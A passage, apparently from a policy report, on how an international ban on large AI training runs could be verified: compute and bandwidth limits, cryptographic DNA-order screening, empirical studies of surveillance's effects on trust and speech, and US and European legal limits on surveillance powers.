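*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses instead on what a secret project could get out of the building. The inspector picks outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted them. Whatever the computation can't predict might be a hidden message. If the unpredicted part comes to 0.01 bits per token, the operator could smuggle out about 1.25 megabytes in a billion tokens. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 800 trillion tokens, but a description of a new training method might fit in a billion.

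Power meters reveal much less, and the AViD summary describes this as an advantage where states worry about their secrets. But to interpret a reading, inspectors have to know how much power the declared work should have used, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. At a site with 100,000 chips, an estimate 5 percent too high would leave room to hide the work of about 5,000 chips.

The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well those people lie. Better lie detectors would help, but a government could use them on anyone. Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's permission, but outsiders can't easily check their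 claims and the other side can't limit what they collect.

These methods can also be very intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses checking limits on research by placing auditors inside organisations, and by securing workplaces so that staff give up their personal devices and use monitored computers. Classifiers might help check whether the work is allowed. An auditor working alongside staff can learn who is ill, who is unhappy and who disagrees with the government, whereas an inspector who sees only a hash of a data stream learns almost nothing about the people who produced it.

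Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. They remained hopeful because more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for missing technology, but that access also exposes the information the technology is meant to protect. Under an agreement signed in 2027, governments would probably have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

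More people now want the technical work to go faster. In July 2026, according to the American think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Money and political interest could speed up this work, but nobody will know whether a tap or meter can withstand attack by a state until people with a state's resources have tried to defeat it.

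### Screening DNA orders without reading them

The same ideas could limit what a government learns about its own people. Under structured transparency, a safeguard Bostrom mentions, each party sees only what its task requires. In 2020 Andrew Trask and colleagues set out five requirements for it.

Companies make DNA to order, and a few customers might order parts of a dangerous virus. Screening every order against a list of hazards would help, but customers do not want to reveal their research, and publishing the list would give would-be attackers a shopping list. SecureDNA, a free screening service, deals with both problems by comparing scrambled versions. In simplified form, the DNA maker's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, H. It then picks a random number r and sends out only Hʳ, which hides the piece. Servers that hold shares of a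 secret key k raise this to the power k and return it. The maker's computer removes r:

H → Hʳ → Hʳᵏ → Hᵏ

The hazard list contains numbers scrambled in the same way with the same key. If Hᵏ is on it, the piece matches a hazard. The check doesn't reveal the order to the servers or the list to the customer.

This screening provides *input privacy* because nobody has to reveal the raw data. *Output privacy* means limiting what the answer gives away, and here the answer shows only whether there was a match. *Input verification* means checking that the data are genuine, which is a weak point because a maker could screen one sequence and produce another. *Output verification* means checking that the screening ran correctly. *Flow governance* covers who can change the rules, and splitting the key among several servers prevents any one of them from doing so alone.

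Matching against a list is an easy case because the computer only has to recognise something. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and assesses whether the person is fit for duty. The employer wants to confirm, without seeing the records, that the assessment follows from them. Ideally the proof would be short as well as private, but earlier theoretical work found limits on short proofs for some computations even without a privacy requirement.

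### Could a later government remove the limits?

These measures protect people only as long as the limits stay in place. The hazard list is just a file, and a government could add to it. Governments have extended surveillance powers they inherited to new purposes before. Some proposals set weak limits even as written. *Article IX*, a draft treaty text on monitoring AI research from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has officials report their findings while "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible", and the officials themselves would decide how much that was.

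Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to compare photos that iPhone users uploaded with fingerprints of known images of child abuse. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple replied that it would refuse, and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety groups in at least two jurisdictions. It dropped the plan the following year.

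Apple's rule about two jurisdictions is an example of shared control. Suppose five organisations hold shares of a key, any three can use it, and each has a 20 percent chance of giving in to a government's demand. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 6 percent. If one law binds all five, they offer little more protection than one. Shared control is therefore more convincing between rival states than within one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which both sides supply computers and compare results, so neither has to trust the other's machines. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But two governments that both want to watch their scientists more closely could agree to do so.

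Physical limits are harder to remove secretly. Kowitt's circuit has no software, so a government that wanted to measure more of a warhead would have to rebuild it. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar limit for AI, in which chips are split into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Text can pass through a slow link, but the updates that chips exchange during training are much larger. For example, if one update for a model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes, a link that carries one megabyte a second would need more than two days to send it. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text every second. Developers can compress the updates or send fewer of them, so the limit needs a large margin. But removing it would mean changing the equipment in every data centre, and the staff would notice.

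Narrow sensors also protect people because a power meter can't read messages, even if the law changes. They protect people less when they are everywhere. Sacramento's utility, for example, gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity. What monitors store also matters, since future software can do little with an archive of hashes unless it can guess the original data.

Each of these protections also makes honest changes harder. A warhead built in 1985 will contain the same materials in 2035, apart from some radioactive decay, so negotiators can choose the time windows once. An AI agreement would have to lower its thresholds as training methods improved, and perhaps monitor new kinds of chip, so its negotiators would need to leave some way of altering the equipment. A later government could use that too.

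## Studies of what surveillance does to people

Even if the taps and meters reveal little, enforcers of an AI ban would probably also rely on informants, interviews and travel records. Researchers have measured how surveillance affects trust, reading, speech, protest and crime. Nearly all of them studied surveillance of whole populations, often by governments that also punished people for their opinions, so only some of the results apply to chip factories and laboratories.

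### Informers and trust in East Germany

The Stasi's informers may have made East Germans less trusting, but the Stasi may also have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. A simple comparison of counties cannot separate these two explanations. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch 2019, published in an economics journal in 2021) dealt with this problem by using a peculiarity of how the Stasi was organised.

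The East German government decided nearly all policy centrally, but each of the Stasi's district offices could choose how to secure its own territory. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar industries and the same laws but different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs, using only the part of the difference in informers that could be predicted from informer numbers in the other counties of each district. For example, if the other counties in one district averaged 50 informers per 10,000 people and those in the next district averaged 35, the comparison relies on that gap. It is therefore not distorted if the Stasi recruited extra informers in one of the two counties because of trouble at a local factory.

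Data on people's later lives come from a household survey that followed East Germans from 1990. The researchers classified people by where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 inhabitants, not counting those who only provided meeting places. The table shows the estimated effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 inhabitants, which is one standard deviation.

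| Outcome after reunification | Effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

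The effect on trust is small for any one person: it would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. But it was still measurable in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The effect on income is large enough to matter to a household.

One weakness of the design is that district policy added little to the ordinary differences between counties. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border differed by 15 informers per 10,000 people on average, compared with 12 for neighbours within the same district. The paired counties showed no clear differences in the 1920s and 1930s, for example in unemployment or voter turnout, but 102 observations may be too few to detect moderate ones.

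The estimates also cover everything the local Stasi did, not only its use of informers. The district of Magdeburg had 8 percent of the population but 17 percent of the telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped. The Stasi also kept suspects out of university and caused people to lose their jobs. Lichter and colleagues identify lower educational attainment as a main reason for the economic losses. They think distrust made people invest less in education, but exclusion from university could have contributed too. A system that watched people as closely without punishing them might do less economic damage.

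*The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an earlier version of the study, also reported fewer patents per person in heavily watched counties during the 1990s and 2000s. This is the closest the research comes to showing an effect on innovation, but it deserves less weight than the other results because it came from a different method and is not among the main findings of the 2019 version.

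### Reading, searching and speaking

Surveillance has a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or activity because they think someone is watching. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's mass collection of phone records and internet communications. Because the public learned of the surveillance suddenly, researchers could look for changes in behaviour before and after that date.

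Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, puts the resulting fall in searches for certain sensitive terms at 5 percent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes the change as small but definite, and says some press reports wildly exaggerated it by suggesting that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words altogether. The data end in December 2013, so they cannot show whether people later returned to their old habits.

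Penney studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", fitting one straight line to the traffic before June 2013 and another to the traffic afterwards. If, for example, the first line predicts 100,000 views for that month and the second starts at 70,000, the immediate drop is 30 percent. Any change in slope is a longer-term effect. Penney found both an immediate drop and a change in slope. Reported sizes of the immediate drop range from 20 percent, in the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, to over 30 percent, in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017).

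Penney also checked that overall Wikipedia traffic had not fallen in the same way. But other events could have affected interest in terrorism. If the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 sent more readers to these articles that spring, traffic would have dropped by summer even without news about surveillance. The Signpost points out that combined counts of desktop and mobile reading go back only to 2015, so some of the missing readers may have switched to their phones.

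Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who is reminded of surveillance. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes in Iraq and asked how willing they were to respond. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, people who supported or tolerated surveillance became less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority and more willing when they thought they were in the majority. So a chilling effect can occur even among people who approve of being watched. However, 255 people is a small sample to divide by attitude, and answers about a fictional post may not predict what people would do on their own accounts.

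In a much larger experiment, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, and reminded a random subset that the government monitors communications. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. An assurance of privacy made no difference. The experiment measured only the added effect of a reminder, which probably understates how much surveillance silences people there, because everyone in the comparison group also lived under it and many presumably knew.

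A recent preregistered experiment found mixed evidence of a chilling effect. Festic, Buchi and colleagues followed 827 people for six weeks and randomly showed them accounts of surveillance through digital data at 19 points. Participants felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information or disclosing it after reading an account than when they had not read one. But people who read more accounts were not reliably less comfortable than people who read fewer. The discomfort may wear off between reminders, or six weeks of reading may be too little to change a settled attitude. The study also measured comfort, and people can feel less comfortable without changing what they do.

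The effect of surveillance on obedience may also fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that monitoring in China made people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakened as people got used to being monitored and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules. The lasting fall in Wikipedia traffic that Penney found suggests that surveillance can have lasting effects, though a general loss of interest in terrorism after 2013 would produce the same fall.

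It is also unclear who is most affected. *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Penney, Slate, 2017) reports a survey in which women and younger internet users said surveillance would deter them more. In an experiment, Festic and colleagues found that women were less comfortable to begin with, but did not find that reading about surveillance affected them more than it affected men. The experiment is better evidence, since people asked about an imagined situation tend to exaggerate their concern for privacy.

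The better-designed studies suggest that reminding people of surveillance has a modest effect on average, but the effect could still be large for a few people. If 97 percent of Kazakhs answer as before and 3 percent fall silent, the 3 percent may include most of those with criticisms to make.

### Protest and political prisoners in China

These studies measure how people react to being watched. Two studies of China look instead at what a government does with the information.

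*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines Chinese government purchasing records with 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more face-recognition systems in the three months after unrest in their area. Because police bought the systems where they expected trouble, comparing places with and without them would not show whether they reduced unrest. The paper therefore uses the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain help determine whether it also breaks out in a given city. If face recognition works, weather that favours unrest should lead to less unrest in cities whose police have more of these systems.

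The results fit that prediction. An increase of one standard deviation in face recognition weakened the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. High-resolution cameras alone had no detectable effect, but cameras and face recognition together had a larger effect than face recognition alone. This suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them.

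The weather is outside anyone's control, but police decide whether to buy face recognition, and forces that bought it may have become more repressive in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested one possible explanation of this kind, a general enthusiasm for technology. They found it unlikely, because face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies did not reliably weaken the link between weather and unrest.

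The purchases also strengthened the surveillance industry. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for private customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance for one purpose may therefore make it easier for others to buy it for other purposes.

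Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier Chinese system, the Golden Shield Project. Its first phase linked population databases with identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. When someone on a police list books a train to Beijing to present a complaint, for example, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the traveller. The second phase added street cameras. Counties received the systems at different times, so Xu could use a method called difference-in-differences:

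effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it

This removes fixed differences between the two groups and national trends that affected both equally. After the first phase, local spending on public security rose by 11.6 percent more in counties with the system than in those without it. A second method, which accounts for earlier spending, gives an estimate of 3.6 percent.

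In the second phase, each of the 660 pilot counties and city districts gained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than areas outside the pilot. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. This amounts to about 66 more known prisoners a year across all the pilot areas, though the true number may be much higher because outsiders do not learn of every arrest. By 2017 the gap had closed, perhaps because police had already jailed most of the activists they could identify, or because the rest had learned to hide.

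Xu argues that a government that cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people must keep everyone fairly content, for instance through welfare spending. Once it can identify the opponents, jailing them is cheaper. As this theory predicts, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with Golden Shield. The study's main weakness is that the first counties to finish the system may have had unusually ambitious police. Trends before the project were similar in counties with and without the system, which makes this less likely but not impossible.

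### Cameras and crime

The best evidence of benefits concerns ordinary crime. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on surveillance cameras and combined the results of 76 evaluations. Each evaluation compared the change in crime in a place that got cameras with the change in a similar place that did not.

| Place or type of crime | Change relative to places without cameras |
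|---|---|
| All schemes together | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 12% lower |
| City centres | No reliable change |
| Property crime and vehicle crime | 14% lower each |
| Drug crime | 20% lower |
| Violent crime | No reliable change |

Cameras worked better when someone watched the pictures live and when the authorities added other measures. Car parks often got better lighting, fences or guards at the same time, so the cameras probably do not account for the whole 37 percent. Most of the evaluations were not randomised experiments, and most came from Britain and the United States. The pattern still makes sense, because someone planning to steal a car is more likely to take a camera into account than someone in a drunken fight.

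Newer systems can identify people and vehicles, but the evidence on them is thinner. In 2024 Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell more where police had adopted face recognition. Cities that adopt it early may also have better-funded detectives, and the study recorded only whether police had the technology, not how often they used it. Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a randomised trial of number-plate readers in 2011. Police patrolled some of 30 crime hot spots in Virginia with the readers, and neither car theft nor crime in general fell detectably. The patrols were short, so a permanent network of readers might do better.

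A 13 percent reduction in violations would be nearly useless against the technologies Bostrom calls black balls, because a few successful violations could be catastrophic. The results for car parks are more encouraging, because car parks, like chip factories and data centres, have few entrances and so are easier to watch. However, a car park's owner wants to catch thieves, while a data centre's owner may be the violator and may control the cameras.

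### The people a technology ban would watch

A ban on large AI training runs would mostly affect staff at chip factories and data centres, traders who resell chips, and, if the ban extended to methods, AI researchers. The traders would mostly face paperwork and the occasional mistaken investigation. The other two groups could have inspectors at their workplaces for years.

Studies of monitoring at work offer a rough guide to how surveillance might affect factory and data-centre staff. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, covering more than 23,000 workers whose employers monitored them electronically. The monitoring did not improve performance on average. It was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11), accounting for about 1 percent of the differences in stress between workers. More intrusive monitoring tended to have worse effects. An inspector who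 counts chips should therefore cause little harm to the people who install them, as long as the inspector does not also track those people. Nuclear plants have had international monitoring cameras for decades, but there seem to be few or no studies of how their staff feel about them.

Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have already experienced something like a research ban's controls. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States required background checks for scientists who handled certain microbes, and strict records of the samples. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues examined publications on anthrax and Ebola and found that the rules had not driven scientists away overall. More scientists entered the field than before, but turnover among authors rose, and each published paper cost two to five times as much research money. The rules probably caused only part of the increase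 in cost, because government funding had also grown enormously, and laboratories may have spent much of it on buildings or less productive projects.

Fear can spread further when scientists think that investigators are targeting people like them. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It prosecuted several academics, and some of the cases failed. Near the end of the campaign, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In the results, published in 2023, 42 percent said they were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. But the figures are far higher than the three points in Kazakhstan, probably because the respondents knew of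 colleagues who had been arrested.

An AI research ban could easily cause the same fear. Many leading AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, and an agreement between the United States and China would give each government a reason to investigate scientists with ties to the other. If a government linked a list of researchers to a ticketing system like Golden Shield's, it could also stop them at the station, whether they were about to break the ban or criticise it.

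The experience would resemble East Germany's more closely under some methods of surveillance than others. A power meter has little in common with a colleague who secretly files reports. But a laboratory of 1,000 people would need only four secret informers to match the Stasi's average density of informers in the 1980s. An open whistleblower programme is different, because staff know it exists and choose whether to use it. If investigators also recruited informers secretly, staff would find it harder to trust one another.

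Even a good study would miss some of the harm. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay from July 2026, argues that same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis became accepted partly because people could break the rules and show others that the rules were wrong. Closer surveillance might have prevented that, and nobody can count the experiments people never dared to try. Monitoring of chips leaves people free to argue that a ban is mistaken. Limits on research are more troubling in this respect, because they could stop scientists from finding evidence that a method is safe enough to allow.

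Fear would also weaken enforcement. Inspectors cannot see inside every small site, so they would depend on technicians and researchers to report violations. Scientists who expect an investigation to end their careers have good reason to avoid investigators, even when they have done nothing wrong and have information the investigators need.

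## Legal and audit records of surveillance powers

A technician deciding whether to talk to an inspector will want to know what else the government might do with the information. Court rulings, audits and official reports offer some evidence, because they record how agencies used earlier surveillance powers. The United States has an unusually full public record, largely because of the documents Snowden leaked in 2013 and the lawsuits and inquiries that followed.

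### Bulk telephone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant, because analysts had to search all of them to find a terrorist's contacts.

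Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. They could then follow its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If everyone has 75 contacts and none overlap, one search reaches

75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 phone numbers

The NSA broke the rule about suspicion. In 2009 it emerged that the agency had been automatically comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard. A judge of the secret court concluded that a critical part of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively".

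The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, examined whether the programme worked. Officials had credited the phone records and a second programme, Section 702, with helping in 54 terrorism cases, 12 of which involved the phone records. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect in seven years, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

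Two of the five members opposed ending the programme. They argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test of its value, since the records could also quickly show that a foreign plot had no American contacts. That benefit is real but modest for a database covering a large share of the population.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection. Congress banned it the next month, and the NSA stopped in November. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could request only those connected to a particular suspect. The NSA shut down this narrower programme in 2019, after discovering that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The board found in 2020 that the programme had cost $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

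### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, has a much better record of results. It lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of selected foreigners abroad. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The secret court approves the general rules once a year, but not each target. When a target writes to somebody in the United States, the agencies also get that person's side of the conversation.

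The oversight board reported in July 2014 that Section 702 had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases it reviewed. Six months earlier, the same board had found almost no value in the phone records, so it was evidently not just hostile to surveillance or deferential to the agencies. The difference in results could be because Section 702 lets analysts choose targets and read their messages, whereas the phone records were collected in bulk and did not include what was said.

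Officials still give Section 702 a great deal of credit. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a statement in which President Trump called it one reason for American military success in Venezuela and Iran. The 60 percent figure shows how often analysts use the material, but not how often it changed a decision or whether the agencies could have learned the same thing another way.

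The documented misuse mostly concerns the FBI, which searches the collected messages for information about Americans without getting a warrant. A court opinion published in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. In one of them, the FBI looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, though only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search. In another, it looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020.

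These searches have since become much rarer. The FBI counted about 3 million searches for Americans' data in 2021, 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. One investigation of foreign hacking accounted for 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, which makes the drop in 2022 look larger than it was. The number rose 34 percent to 7,413 in 2025, which intelligence officials described as a slight increase. According to California Insider, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2025 that the FBI was following the rules better but that oversight was still "critical". Congressman Jamie Raskin doubts the recent counts and told the House that the FBI "has no idea" how many searches it ran.

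Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. Defense One (2026) reported doubts about whether agencies could add new targets in the meantime and whether companies would keep complying. In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the intelligence community asked Congress to restore the law. Some supporters wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups objected and asked for a warrant requirement. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

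Part of the opposition was about who would use the power. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, writes that Democratic support temporarily collapsed after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, as interim head of the intelligence community. The law had not changed, but legislators had been relying on the judgement of the people in charge.

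### Do powers spread to new purposes?

Searching a foreign intelligence database for campaign donors is a clear case of function creep. Legislatures sometimes widen a power openly, as Congress did in 2024 when it renewed Section 702 and extended the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international trade in drugs such as fentanyl.

Other countries have similar cases. In 2008 officials in the English town of Poole secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The officials used a law that ministers had defended as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. In Singapore, ministers promised in 2020 that officials would use data from the TraceTogether app only to trace COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations.

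The Patriot Act section that lets police search a home and tell the owner later is weaker evidence that police exceed their surveillance powers. The section was never limited to terrorism, and police had used such searches in drug cases before 2001. In the 2013 fiscal year, investigators made 11,129 requests under it. Most concerned drugs, and only 51, about 0.5 percent, concerned terrorism. The police did not exceed what the law said, but fear of terrorism helped Congress pass a general police power, which is a reason to read emergency laws carefully.

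Governments have also reduced surveillance powers. A tribunal ruled against Poole's council. Since 2012, English councils have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and can generally use it only for offences that carry at least six months in prison. Singapore limited police use of contact-tracing data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. In 2011, the NSA stopped collecting records of Americans' emails in bulk because they were of little use. In 2017, after repeatedly breaking the surveillance court's rules, it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a Section 702 target.

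These cases cannot show how often surveillance powers expand beyond their original purpose, because a database that officials use only as promised causes no scandal. They do show that limits are sometimes restored, usually after someone exposes misuse. They also suggest that data are most at risk when other agencies want them. Many agencies would like to know where people went and whom they met, but few have a use for the serial numbers of AI chips beyond enforcing a ban. A chip register should therefore be less tempting to misuse than travel records and interviews with researchers.

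### What American investigators could collect without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's home or papers. For decades, courts excluded most company records from this protection under the "third-party doctrine", which holds that people give up their privacy in information they share with a bank or a phone company.

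The Supreme Court limited this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones nearly everywhere, and that the records let police retrace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time.

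The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) applied the same reasoning to geofence warrants, which police use to get a company's data on every phone that was near a place at a given time. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police asked Google for anonymous data on all phones within 150 metres during the hour around the crime. They narrowed the list in two further steps and obtained the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The court rejected the government's arguments that obtaining data for a short period was not a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Google's records were more revealing than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 readings a day instead of 101, each accurate to around 20 metres.

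Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, reports that the Court voted six to three and that the decision does not ban police from obtaining location histories. Investigators enforcing a technology ban could therefore still ask who had visited a suspicious building, but they would have to satisfy the rules for a search. Neither case concerned data that agencies buy from brokers, so the rulings do not settle how the law treats those purchases.

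Older cases suggest how courts might treat the other ways of finding hidden chips. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. It suggested that satellites might be different because the public generally could not use them, but that argument is much weaker now that companies sell satellite images. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point a heat camera at a house to look for a cannabis grower's lamps. Without a warrant, an inspector could probably use heat to find a data centre, but not to look for a few chips in someone's home.

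In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled on smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city wanted them to run its electricity grid, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easy access. Unlike Naperville, a government searching meter data for illegal AI clusters would be looking for people to prosecute.

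### Inspecting closely regulated businesses

American law allows much more intrusive checks on some businesses. Inspectors may enter gun shops, mines, liquor sellers and junkyards without a warrant, because the owners chose a trade that the government has long supervised closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard that handled stolen car parts, the Supreme Court set three conditions:

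1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the rules to work.
3. The law must limit when, where and what officials may inspect, so that owners know what to expect.

In 2015 the court noted that it had recognised the exception for only those four industries, and refused to add hotels. Lawyers for a chip-monitoring agency could argue that large AI clusters belong on the list because they are dangerous, but data centres do not have a long history of close supervision, and most of their work is harmless.

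The agency might not need the exception. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. But they can get one without any evidence against that owner by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as random selection within an industry. Parshall's proposed random visits would fit this model well. MIRI's demand for continuous access to every cluster of more than 16 chips would be harder to justify this way, and Congress would probably have to make access a condition of a licence.

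The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a close precedent. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the government to get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the owner refused access, and a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. The treaty could therefore oblige the United States to admit foreign inspectors to a site when an American judge has refused to issue the warrant.

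The Fifth Amendment also limits rules aimed at people, because it lets individuals refuse to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registrations as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences, and the court accepted the revised law. An AI ban could similarly offer immunity to people who reported their hidden chips. Researchers in compulsory interviews could invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, although companies cannot.

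### Limits in Europe

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case brought after Snowden's disclosures, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may need to intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats. But it required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks at each stage from the first authorisation to the use and deletion of the data. The court found that the British system violated the right to privacy because a minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms to be used, and officials could search for a named person without prior internal approval. Britain had already changed its law before the ruling, and a senior judge must now also approve such warrants.

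The ruling binds only the United Kingdom, but it is a strong guide to how the court would judge the other 45 members of the Council of Europe. Its reasoning would probably allow governments to scan international data traffic for signs of a forbidden training run. They would need to get independent approval first and explain what they were searching for.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has forbidden police to use live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. Countries that want to use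 the exceptions must also pass their own law.

The list of crimes includes trafficking in nuclear material, drugs and weapons, but not the illegal possession of AI chips. European police could not use live recognition to look for a chip smuggler unless the case also involved a listed crime or lawmakers added an offence to the list. The restriction covers only live recognition, so police may still search recorded footage under looser rules. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for national security or defence, and governments would probably classify some AI treaty enforcement that way.

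### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over limits that existed only in a contract. Anthropic's terms forbade the military to use the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

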